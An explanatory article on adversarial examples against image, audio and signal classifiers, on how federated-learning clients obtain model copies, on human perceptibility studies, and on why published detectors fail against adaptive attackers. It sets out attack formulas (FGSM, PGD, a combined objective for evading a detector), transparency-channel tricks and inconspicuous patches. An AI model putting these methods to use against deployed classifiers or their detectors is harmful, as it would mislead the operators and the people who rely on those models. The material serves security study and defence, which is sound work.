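# Undetectable adversarial examples and the risk to models deployed through federated learning

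## What are adversarial examples, and how does federated learning work?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by less than one per cent of their range on average. The picture looks the same to a person, but a neural network that had labelled it correctly now labels it an ostrich.

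Federated learning is a way to train one model on data that stays with its owners. Many phones, hospitals or companies each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server merges the copies into one.

Participants in federated learning need a copy of the model to train it, and a copy of the model is the most useful thing an attacker can have for making adversarial examples. This may make federated models easier to attack than others, but participants' access alone does not prove it. The copy a participant held during training may differ from the model that victims use, and an attacker may have other ways to obtain or imitate a model.

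### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier takes a list of numbers x as input and returns one label from a fixed set. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink), and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network's answer also depends on its parameters θ, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts to reduce the loss L(θ, x, y). The loss measures error, and is smaller when the model gives the correct label y a higher probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training moves the parameters a short step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and repeats this many times over the data.

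An attacker applies the same calculus to the other variable. She leaves the parameters alone and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel. A positive entry means that raising that pixel makes the model's error worse. Her problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of changes, ‖δ‖ is a norm (a measure of how large the changes are) and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change she may make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed the problem in this form and treated earlier attacks as attempts to solve it. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong. If the budget is small enough, even the worst permitted change may leave the model's label unchanged.

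Two norms are common in the literature. The maximum norm, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can rank two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 784 pixels of the digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while filling in one blank pixel completely gives 1 for both. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing the norm and the scale of the pixels.

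Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap method of attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The altered input is x′. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Since an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker gains nothing by moving some pixels less than others, and the method can ignore the size of each gradient entry. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, which is 0 to 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, emphasizes this practical step.

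FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it produced error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for budgets between 2 and 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey. A sixteenfold larger budget thus bought the attacker very little, which suggests that a single long step makes poor use of the room available. The obvious remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

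xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the input after t steps and α is the length of one step. The projection Π brings the result back within the budget. Under the L∞ norm, if a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, Π sets it to the nearest permitted value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may run the procedure several times.

Nobody can say exactly how close PGD comes to the true maximum, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the losses it reached were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better, but granted that there may be isolated peaks that no such search finds. A model's robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs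 that it still classifies correctly, is therefore always its accuracy against the attacks that someone has tried.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows how such a small change to an input can change the model's output. Suppose the input has 1,000 numbers. The model multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products, and a positive total means "cat" while a negative one means "dog". Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and a certain picture of a cat scores 0.4. The attacker lowers each input number by 0.03 where its weight is positive and raises it by 0.03 where its weight is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.6. The score falls from 0.4 to −0.2, so the model labels the picture "dog".

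Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect on the score is 0.0006 × √1,000, or about 0.02, which is far too little to change the label. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on a smaller, deliberately chosen disturbance. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that such a disturbance moves the score by ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change to any one pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even when ε stays the same.

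They then argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because these networks behave too much like linear models, and their experiments seemed to support this. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. A maxout network, a more elaborate model of the period, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

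The attack's success does not prove the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise and found that a picture and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of the network. The network was *less* linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that run partly against the gradient at the original image, which would be impossible in a linear model. The arithmetic of cats and dogs is best taken as an intuition about what happens when an input has very many components, not as a theory of deep networks.

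### Origins, and what the attacker knows

Adversarial examples were in use before they had that name. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of malware classifier, including neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that imperceptible changes could cause image networks to make mistakes, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

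The two groups posed the problem differently, and both versions are still in use. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would make the network return a wrong label of their choosing. Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance, as in the formula above, and pushed the classifier as far towards the wrong answer as that distance allowed. They did this because a defender can easily stop an input that barely crosses the boundary between "malicious" and "legitimate" by moving the boundary slightly.

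All this assumes that the attacker can compute a gradient, which depends on her access to the model. With white-box access, she knows everything about the model, including its parameters. With black-box access, she has only its outputs or a substitute model she has built. Grey-box access is in between. She may know the architecture and the kind of training data, for example, but not the parameters. Biggio and colleagues compared an attacker who knew everything with one who knew only the type of classifier and how it represented its inputs. The less informed attacker collected her own data, trained a surrogate classifier on them and attacked the surrogate. If she could query the real classifier, she could use its outputs as labels to make the surrogate a closer match.

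*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes score-based black-box attacks, which need the model's numerical confidence, from decision-based ones, which need only its predicted label. It lists attacks through a surrogate model separately. These depend on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another.

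### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, FedAvg (federated averaging), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and designed it with phones in mind. A phone holds text and photographs that would improve a keyboard or a photo application, but its owner may not want to upload them. FedAvg leaves the data on the phone and sends the model there instead. The participants are called clients, and one round works as follows.

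1. The server picks some of the clients at random and broadcasts the current global model to them, which means every one of its parameters.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data by ordinary gradient descent, in one or more passes.
3. Each client uploads its new parameters. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving each client a weight in proportion to the number of samples it holds. The average is the global model for the next round.

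Suppose two clients take part, one with 100 samples and one with 300, and after local training a certain parameter is 0.2 on the first client and 0.6 on the second. The server computes (100/400) × 0.2 + (300/400) × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. A plain average would have given 0.4. The server does the same for every parameter in the model. One of the digit recognisers in the original experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, though it was not a large network.

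Averaging two working networks often produces one that does not work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers, each on its own 600 images. When the two had started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they had started from the same parameters, the average had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on its broadcast to give all clients the same starting parameters in every round, so it cannot simply omit that step. The broadcast also gives a copy of the model to every chosen client, including any dishonest ones.

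*On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) classes clients as insiders, who have access to the weights, the training procedure and their own data, and everyone else as outsiders, who can at best intercept messages or query the model. The paper concludes that most attacks on federations are white-box. This is hard to dispute for attacks on training, but whether an attack using adversarial examples is white-box depends on which version of the model the insider has, which depends on the kind of federation.

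### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by several dozen researchers, distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, typically between a million and ten billion of them. The server selects 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, and training a model takes about 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days. Devices drop out when they lose their connection or run out of battery, and each device will probably take part only once. The best-known example is Google's phone keyboard. Apple has also used federated learning for its own keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri".

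In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, such as hospitals training a shared model on medical scans or firms assessing financial risk. They are nearly always online and can take part in every round.

This difference matters a lot to an attacker. A hospital that takes part until the end of training can hold the final model, or nearly the final model. A phone that took part in round 300 of 2,000 holds a model that the server has since revised 1,700 times. Avent and colleagues call this "stale" white-box access. It is a form of grey-box access to the model people actually use, and how useful it is to the attacker depends on how well adversarial examples made with the old version work on the new one.

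Clients also differ in their data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Data in a federation are almost always non-IID. For example, people who write the same words form their letters differently, and kangaroos appear mainly in photographs taken in Australia or in zoos. The same label can cover different things, such as parked cars that are covered in snow in one region but not in another, and two people with different tastes can label the same sentence differently. Some clients also have far more data than others.

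Experiments capture only part of how clients' data differ. Most divide an ordinary data set among simulated clients by label, so that different clients hold mostly different classes. According to Avent and colleagues, how real client data differ remains an important open question, so it is uncertain how well attack experiments that use these artificial splits reflect real deployments. The differences may matter to an attacker because local training on unlike data makes the clients' models diverge before the server averages them, and because a surrogate model she trains only on her own data may poorly approximate one trained on everyone's.

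In all these cases, the clients hold the same kind of record about different people. In vertical federated learning, which is less common, the clients hold different facts about the same people and make each prediction jointly.

### Attacks on the training and attacks on the finished model

A malicious client can falsify her data or alter the parameters she uploads, either to make the global model worse for everybody or to plant a backdoor, a fault she can trigger later with inputs of her choice. This interference with training is usually called poisoning. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and uses an adversarial example against it after training. This distinction is standard. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research, uses it, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the United States' standards institute, also classifies attacks by the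 stage of learning at which they occur.

The word "targeted" causes confusion between the two literatures. In work on adversarial examples, a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, but in work on federated learning, the term often means a backdoor.

Avent and colleagues point out that people use a finished model in much the same way however it was trained, so federation mainly adds new opportunities for attack during training. They also hold that broadcasting the model to clients makes defences against white-box evasion more necessary than they would be in a data centre. These claims are compatible because federation can change how an attacker gets the model without changing what she does with it afterwards. An evasion attacker can train honestly as a client, upload an honest update and keep her copy of the model.

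### Three meanings of "undetectable"

People who call an adversarial example undetectable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Undetectable" may mean that nobody who looks at the input notices the change. The budget ε is an imperfect proxy for this. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observes that a larger ε makes an attack more likely to succeed but also more likely to be visible. No single value marks where people begin to notice. The budget of 0.25 in the MNIST experiments, a quarter of the full range of every pixel, leaves the digits easy to read, but people can read a digit easily and still notice that it has been changed.

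"Undetectable" may mean that software does not flag the adversarial example. A detector is a program that tries to flag or reject such examples before anyone relies on the model's output. A picture that looks normal to a person may still have statistical peculiarities that a program can measure, and the attacker can try to remove these too. Biggio and colleagues added a term to their attack that drew the altered file towards regions where legitimate files are common. They did this to make evasion more reliable, but an input that resembles legitimate ones should also be harder to detect. The attacker might have to change more of the file as a result. A serious test of a detector must include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they will face.

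"Undetectable" may also mean that preparing the attack leaves no trace the model's operator could see. Whether it leaves one depends on the attacker's access to the model. Score-based and decision-based attacks send queries to the victim's model, and an operator who keeps a log can look for them. An attacker who trains a surrogate on data from elsewhere sends no queries, and neither does one who has a copy of the model, since she can compute every gradient on her own machine. A client in federated learning receives such a copy, current or stale, as a normal part of a round, and nothing in FedAvg would show the server what else she computes with it. The operator then can't notice the attack until the altered input reaches a machine the operator can observe, which may never happen.

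## Can people notice the changes?

Each pixel of a colour picture on an ordinary screen has three numbers from 0 to 255, for the intensity of red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm lets the attacker change each number by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) can take any values between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208). Hardly anyone would notice this change in a single pixel, but the attacker can change every pixel, and whether people notice the result depends on the picture.

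Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm because digital instruments round their measurements, which removes any change smaller than a rounding step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since what people see also depends on how many pixels change.

A change with a large norm can go unnoticed, and one with a small norm can be obvious. Shifting a page of black print by one pixel flips many pixels at the edges of the letters between black and white. The maximum norm of that change is 1, about 32 times the budget of 8/255, yet the page looks the same to a reader. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point for slight shifts and rotations, and adds that a change with a small norm can alter what people see if it removes a few important edges.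 Visibility also depends on the part of the image that is changed, so faint grain that is invisible in foliage may show in a clear sky. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noticed informally that small changes can look larger in dark regions.

The Euclidean norm is a poor measure of how people see a change, even on handwritten digits. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart. Adding a uniform grey haze of 0.115 to all 784 pixels of the 7 is a change with the same norm, but the digit would still look like a 7.

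### Measures built to imitate the eye

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked people to rate how faithful adversarial images were to the originals. They concluded that the usual norms do not correlate with human judgement, and tested fifteen other measures as replacements.

One common alternative to a norm is SSIM, the structural similarity index. It compares two pictures window by window:

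SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each picture, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and c and k are small constants. Identical windows score 1. If the attacker adds noise of plus or minus 8 levels, unrelated to the picture, a flat window scores about 58.5/(64 + 58.5) = 0.48 with the usual k of 58.5. A busy window whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 scores about 0.99. SSIM therefore distinguishes noise added to sky from the same noise added to foliage, which the norms do not.

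LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two pictures through a neural network and compares their activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that the calculation first scales the activations at each position to length 1, then applies weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A higher value means a greater difference.

Neither measure has an agreed threshold at which people begin to notice changes. *RAID* (2025), a data set for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, while LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and 0.40. *RAID* avoids calling any of these changes imperceptible, because a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low.

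Other papers are less careful. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared change in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats a change as invisible if PSNR is above 40 decibels and SSIM is above 0.985. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* uses a PSNR threshold of 30 decibels. If an attacker moves every value in a picture by 8 levels, the PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255/8), or 30.1 decibels, which meets the second threshold but is about 10 decibels below the first.

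LPIPS is also vulnerable because it relies on a neural network. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that such measures inherit the networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) took cases in which people and the measures agreed about which of two pictures was closer to a third. Changes too small for people to see often reversed the measures' ranking. An attacker could instead ask a person to judge similarity. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) used human judgements in the search for adversarial examples and found that the search needed only a few rounds.

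### What people see when they are looking

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports the largest of the recent viewing tests. After seeing examples of a strong and a weak alteration, each of the 330 participants judged 50 photographs. These showed ten birds, each in one unaltered version and four versions altered with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants did poorly at the smallest budgets, but spotted most of the altered photographs at 4/255 and over 80 per cent at 8/255.

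An attacker doesn't need a budget of 8/255, at which most people noticed the changes, to fool an ordinary network. In the same paper, a standard network's accuracy on the birds fell from 73.7 per cent to 0.15 per cent at 1/255. A network given adversarial training by the method of Mądry and colleagues, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, still classified 27.8 per cent correctly at 1/255, and its accuracy fell to 4.6 per cent only at 8/255. This defence pushed the attacker towards visible changes, but it also reduced accuracy on untouched pictures to 34.6 per cent.

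Other tests give different figures for the same budget. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers trying to pick out altered photographs of faces did no better than guessing at 4/255 and were right 60.8 per cent of the time at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that take both pictures and text, mixed 25 altered pictures with 25 clean ones. People flagged 27.4 per cent of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42 per cent at 16/255. The bird survey may have been easier because each participant saw several versions of the same photograph, but the pictures and attacks also differed, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

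The same paper compared four attacks at a fixed budget of ε = 16/255. Ten people each saw ten pictures from every attack and had to choose the twenty that looked most altered. They chose 84 per cent of the pictures from one attack, 54 per cent from another, and about 30 per cent from each of the remaining two. These figures are not detection rates, because all forty pictures were altered and people had to choose half. They do show that ε alone is a poor guide to which of two attacks is easier to see.

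Forced-choice tests also don't record how sure people are. For attacks with no norm limit, *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", along with attention checks for participants.

In all of these tests, people knew that some of the pictures might be altered and looked for signs of it. People doing ordinary work have no such warning and may dismiss what they see as camera noise or poor compression, so detection rates would probably be lower in practice.

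### Can people tell what the machine will see?

An inspector who noticed something odd might still be useful if she could guess how the model would misclassify it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) argues that people can. In the first of its eight experiments, participants saw patterns that look like no particular object but that a network had labelled "bagel", "pinwheel" and so on, and were asked to guess the machine's label. Given that label and a random alternative, they chose the machine's label 74 per cent of the time. In a version with 48 labels to choose from, 88 per cent of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance.

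That last figure refers to people, not correct answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found that participants matched the machine on only about 10 per cent of the images, against 2 per cent by chance. On handwritten digits with a few altered pixels, which are closer to a real attack, they matched it 16 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with four labels per image. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the machine on 49.8 per cent of images. When the wrong labels shared some obvious feature with the image, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out implausible answers. Zhou and Firestone themselves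 doubted that anybody could decipher attacks that spread tiny changes over every pixel.

Adversarial changes can also cause people to make mistakes when they see an image only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues made images to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is enough to see, and showed the images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones. They also made more than on images with the same disturbance turned upside down, so a general loss of quality cannot explain the whole effect. With unlimited time, people generally gave the right answer.

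Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used budgets from 2 to 16. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture, each pushed towards a different wrong class, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, though neither showed one. At a budget of 2, people chose as the attack predicted on 52 per cent of trials, where chance is 50. A network not used to make the images did so on 85.3 per cent. The human effect is real, since it appeared in three experiments with nearly 400 people each, but two percentage points is too small an effect to warn somebody looking at one picture.

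Some images fool a model without containing any small change that an inspector could find. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures that two adversarially trained networks would confidently label differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people classified 1,008 such pictures, and each of the four networks used to make them matched people's choices about half the time. The four had to average one half, because when two networks disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the person. One network could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while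 people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Training the networks to resist small changes had not made them categorise images the way people do.

### Hiding a change in sound

Attackers can hide changes more systematically in audio because a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to remove parts of a recording that listeners would not hear.

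Someone attacking a speech recogniser can use the same calculation in reverse. She divides the recording into short overlapping windows and works out, for each window and frequency, how loud an added sound could be before a listener heard it. Then she searches for a disturbance that makes the recogniser output the words she chose, adding a penalty to the loss wherever the disturbance exceeds that threshold. The permitted change is large during a loud vowel or a chord of music and tiny during a pause. A single value of ε for the whole recording would either be stricter than necessary during the vowel or allow an audible hiss during the pause.

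Changes to a recording are easiest to hide when the recording reaches the model as a file. A loudspeaker, a microphone and the echoes of a room all distort the changes, and the louder ones that survive are easier to hear.

### Stickers, patches and printed objects

An attacker who alters a physical object faces a similar problem, because the camera's angle, distance and lighting vary. She often needs a change that anybody can see, and relies on people not thinking it important. Zhou and Firestone describe a small, colourful sticker that makes a network classify a banana as a toaster. They also tested people on computer models of objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network classifies as a power drill from several angles. Others have 3D-printed such objects. A sticker on a road sign could pass for graffiti or an advertisement, and a driver who can still read the correct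 speed limit has no reason to report it.

A patch can be hard to notice, at least on a screen. *IAP* (2025) describes a method that chooses a patch's position and colours so that it blends into the picture. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with clean ones. They correctly identified the altered picture 94.5 per cent of the time with an older kind of patch and 4.2 per cent of the time with the new kind. They could also answer that both pictures looked clean, so the 4.2 per cent is not comparable with scores from tests in which guessing alone would get 50 per cent.

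Experts may tolerate more noise than the bird survey suggests. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six American election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which levels of noise were imperceptible. They accepted 16/255 in the maximum norm, four times the level at which people in the bird survey spotted most of the altered pictures. The group was small and the material was different, but no single value of ε seems likely to suit both birds on a screen and election materials.

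### Inputs that nobody inspects

A person may see a different image on the screen from the one the model receives. *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* describes an attack through the transparency channel of an image file. A viewing program blends each pixel with the background, while a model that ignores transparency reads the stored colour. For example, a dark grey pixel stored as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an opacity of 0.25, appears on a white background as 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, a light grey. The attacker can use this to show the inspector a normal picture and give the model a different one, without limiting the change to a small ε.

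Many inputs are not pictures. *adverSCarial* examines programs that identify types of cell from tables of gene activity. An attack on a single gene, ICAM1, targeted the classification of B cells, a kind of immune cell, yet the usual map of cell clusters looked much the same afterwards. The changes were easier to see in a heatmap of the 100 most variable genes, so a biologist who drew one might notice them. Radio receivers that classify signals and brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands, act on a stream of numbers within a fraction of a second, so people have even less chance to notice a change. A technician could plot either recording, but she would have no obvious correct appearance to compare it with, and the device would already have acted.

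People offer real protection when they judge the content themselves before anyone acts on the model's answer. A radiologist who reads every scan doesn't need to notice that one has been altered. A subtle change should leave a tumour as visible to her as before, so her reading will contradict the model's if the model misses it. But if the hospital uses the model to decide which scans she reads, she may never see the ones it wrongly clears.

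## Can software detect adversarial examples?

A program can check every input before anyone relies on the model's answer, including scans that a radiologist never sees. Detectors often catch nearly all the adversarial examples made by an attacker who doesn't know a detector is in use. They are less reliable against an attacker who knows how they work. In 2017 two researchers tested ten published detection methods and found a way around every one.

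### What detectors look for

The most direct approach is to train a second network to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones. The defender attacks his own classifier to make an adversarial version of each training picture, labels the two groups and trains the second network on both. He can also add an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, so that a digit recogniser with ten labels gets an eleventh. Or he can feed the second network the activations of the classifier's inner layers, where a picture of a cat that the classifier is about to label "dog" may produce an odd pattern. All of these methods work only if adversarial examples share something a network can learn, and the second network is as open to attack as the first.

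Other detectors compute a statistic for each input and flag the input if the value would be unusual for clean data. The simplest statistic is the classifier's confidence in its answer. A more elaborate one is the distance between the input's activations and those of training examples with the label the classifier gave it. Some detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each picture as a sum of standard patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the data they account for. The last patterns contribute very little to ordinary pictures, so a larger contribution could be a sign of tampering.

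An adversarial example often lies just across the border between two classes, where a small disturbance may push it back. A third group of detectors therefore blurs the picture, reduces the number of colour levels or adds random noise, and runs the classifier again. If the answer changes, the detector flags the picture. Dropout gives a similar test without changing the picture. It switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run, and the detector checks whether the answers agree.

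Stateful detectors record earlier inputs so that they can spot many similar ones. An attacker who can only query a model may have to send tens of thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. Stateful detection does not help against an attacker who works on her own copy of the model.

### Ten methods and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from seven recent papers. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Their attack looks for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that produces a chosen wrong label t:

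minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here ℓ is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t, and it stops falling once t leads by a margin the attacker chooses. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the program searches for a good value. The scores are logits, the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

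They tried each method against up to three attackers. The first didn't know about the detector and attacked only the classifier. The second knew everything, including the detector's parameters. The third knew the design and the training procedure but not the parameters or the exact training data, so she trained a surrogate and attacked that. The table gives the results for the first two. "Distortion" is the average Euclidean size of the change, which was 2.05 on MNIST without any defence.

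| Method | Attacker who did not know about it | Attacker who knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant 40% false alarms | Always succeeded; distortion 2.26 on MNIST |
| Second network that reads the picture | Caught 98% on MNIST; same failure on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded; distortion 2.31 on MNIST |
| Second network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded with 34% more distortion |
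| Last principal components of the picture | Worked on MNIST; found no difference on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded by leaving those components alone |
| Classifier that uses only the first components | No separate test | Succeeded more easily than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms, 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% | No need to test |
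| Comparison of a set of pictures with a clean set | Missed a set of 100, and one of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | No need to test |
| Distance from training examples in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST; failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST with distortion 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; distortion 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of attacks that barely crossed the border | Succeeded with no extra distortion |

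Two of these, the classifier on reduced inputs and the blur, try to neutralise an attack rather than flag it, so they are not strictly detectors. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the defences. The designers had mostly tested on weak attacks. For example, the network that reads inner layers caught 99 per cent of examples made with simple methods such as FGSM, but its performance collapsed when Carlini and Wagner switched to their stronger attack.

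The PCA detector shows how easily a designer can mistake a quirk of the data for a property of adversarial examples. On MNIST, the last principal components did separate adversarial images from normal ones. Those components mostly describe the pixels around the edge, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle of the frame, and typical attacks turn some of these pixels faintly grey. CIFAR-10 pictures have no blank border, and the difference disappeared.

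The distance measure in the last hidden layer also failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each picture with its nearest adversarial version and found that the measure rated the adversarial version as more typical 80 per cent of the time. On MNIST, the informed attacker had to nearly double her distortion to evade the same detector, enough for people to begin to notice something wrong, but no method forced visible changes on CIFAR-10.

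Withholding the detector's parameters made little difference. Against the extra-class method, the third attacker trained on one half of the data while the defender trained on the other, and 98 per cent of her examples worked. Their distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 without a detector. The dropout detector was slightly harder to fool. Examples made on the attacker's own version fooled the defender's 90 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent if she accepted 15 per cent more distortion.

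### One objective for two programs

To beat a detector, an attacker who knows it adds its verdict to the problem she was already solving:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. If D is differentiable, she can take its gradient with respect to the input, as she does for the classifier, and run PGD on the sum. The only new thing she needs is a formula whose value falls as the input becomes less suspicious. Blurring is the easiest case. It averages each pixel with its neighbours, which is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, so she attacks the longer network.

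Carlini and Wagner merged a classifier with a separate detector by treating the detector's alarm as one more label. The alarm's score is (D + 1) × M, where M is the classifier's highest score and D is the detector's output, which is above zero when the detector flags the input. If M is 10, a D of 0.2 gives the alarm the highest score, 12, while a D of −0.2 gives it 8, so the classifier's own label stays on top. An input that gives the attacker's target label t the highest score is therefore misclassified and also undetected, and the attacker can search for one using her existing code unchanged.

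Adding the two goals together can fail when they conflict. Suppose an input has two pixels, the direction that most increases the classifier's error is (3, 1), and the direction that most lowers the detector's score is (−30, 10). Their sum is (−27, 11). A step in that direction lowers the detector's score, but its effect on the classifier's error is proportional to 3 × (−27) + 1 × 11 = −70, so it undoes the misclassification. With a smaller λ, which gives the detector less weight, the step increases the classifier's error but also raises the detector's score. At some values of λ, the attack alternates between the two and fools neither program. The researcher then reports that most adversarial examples were caught, although inputs that fool both programs may exist nearby.

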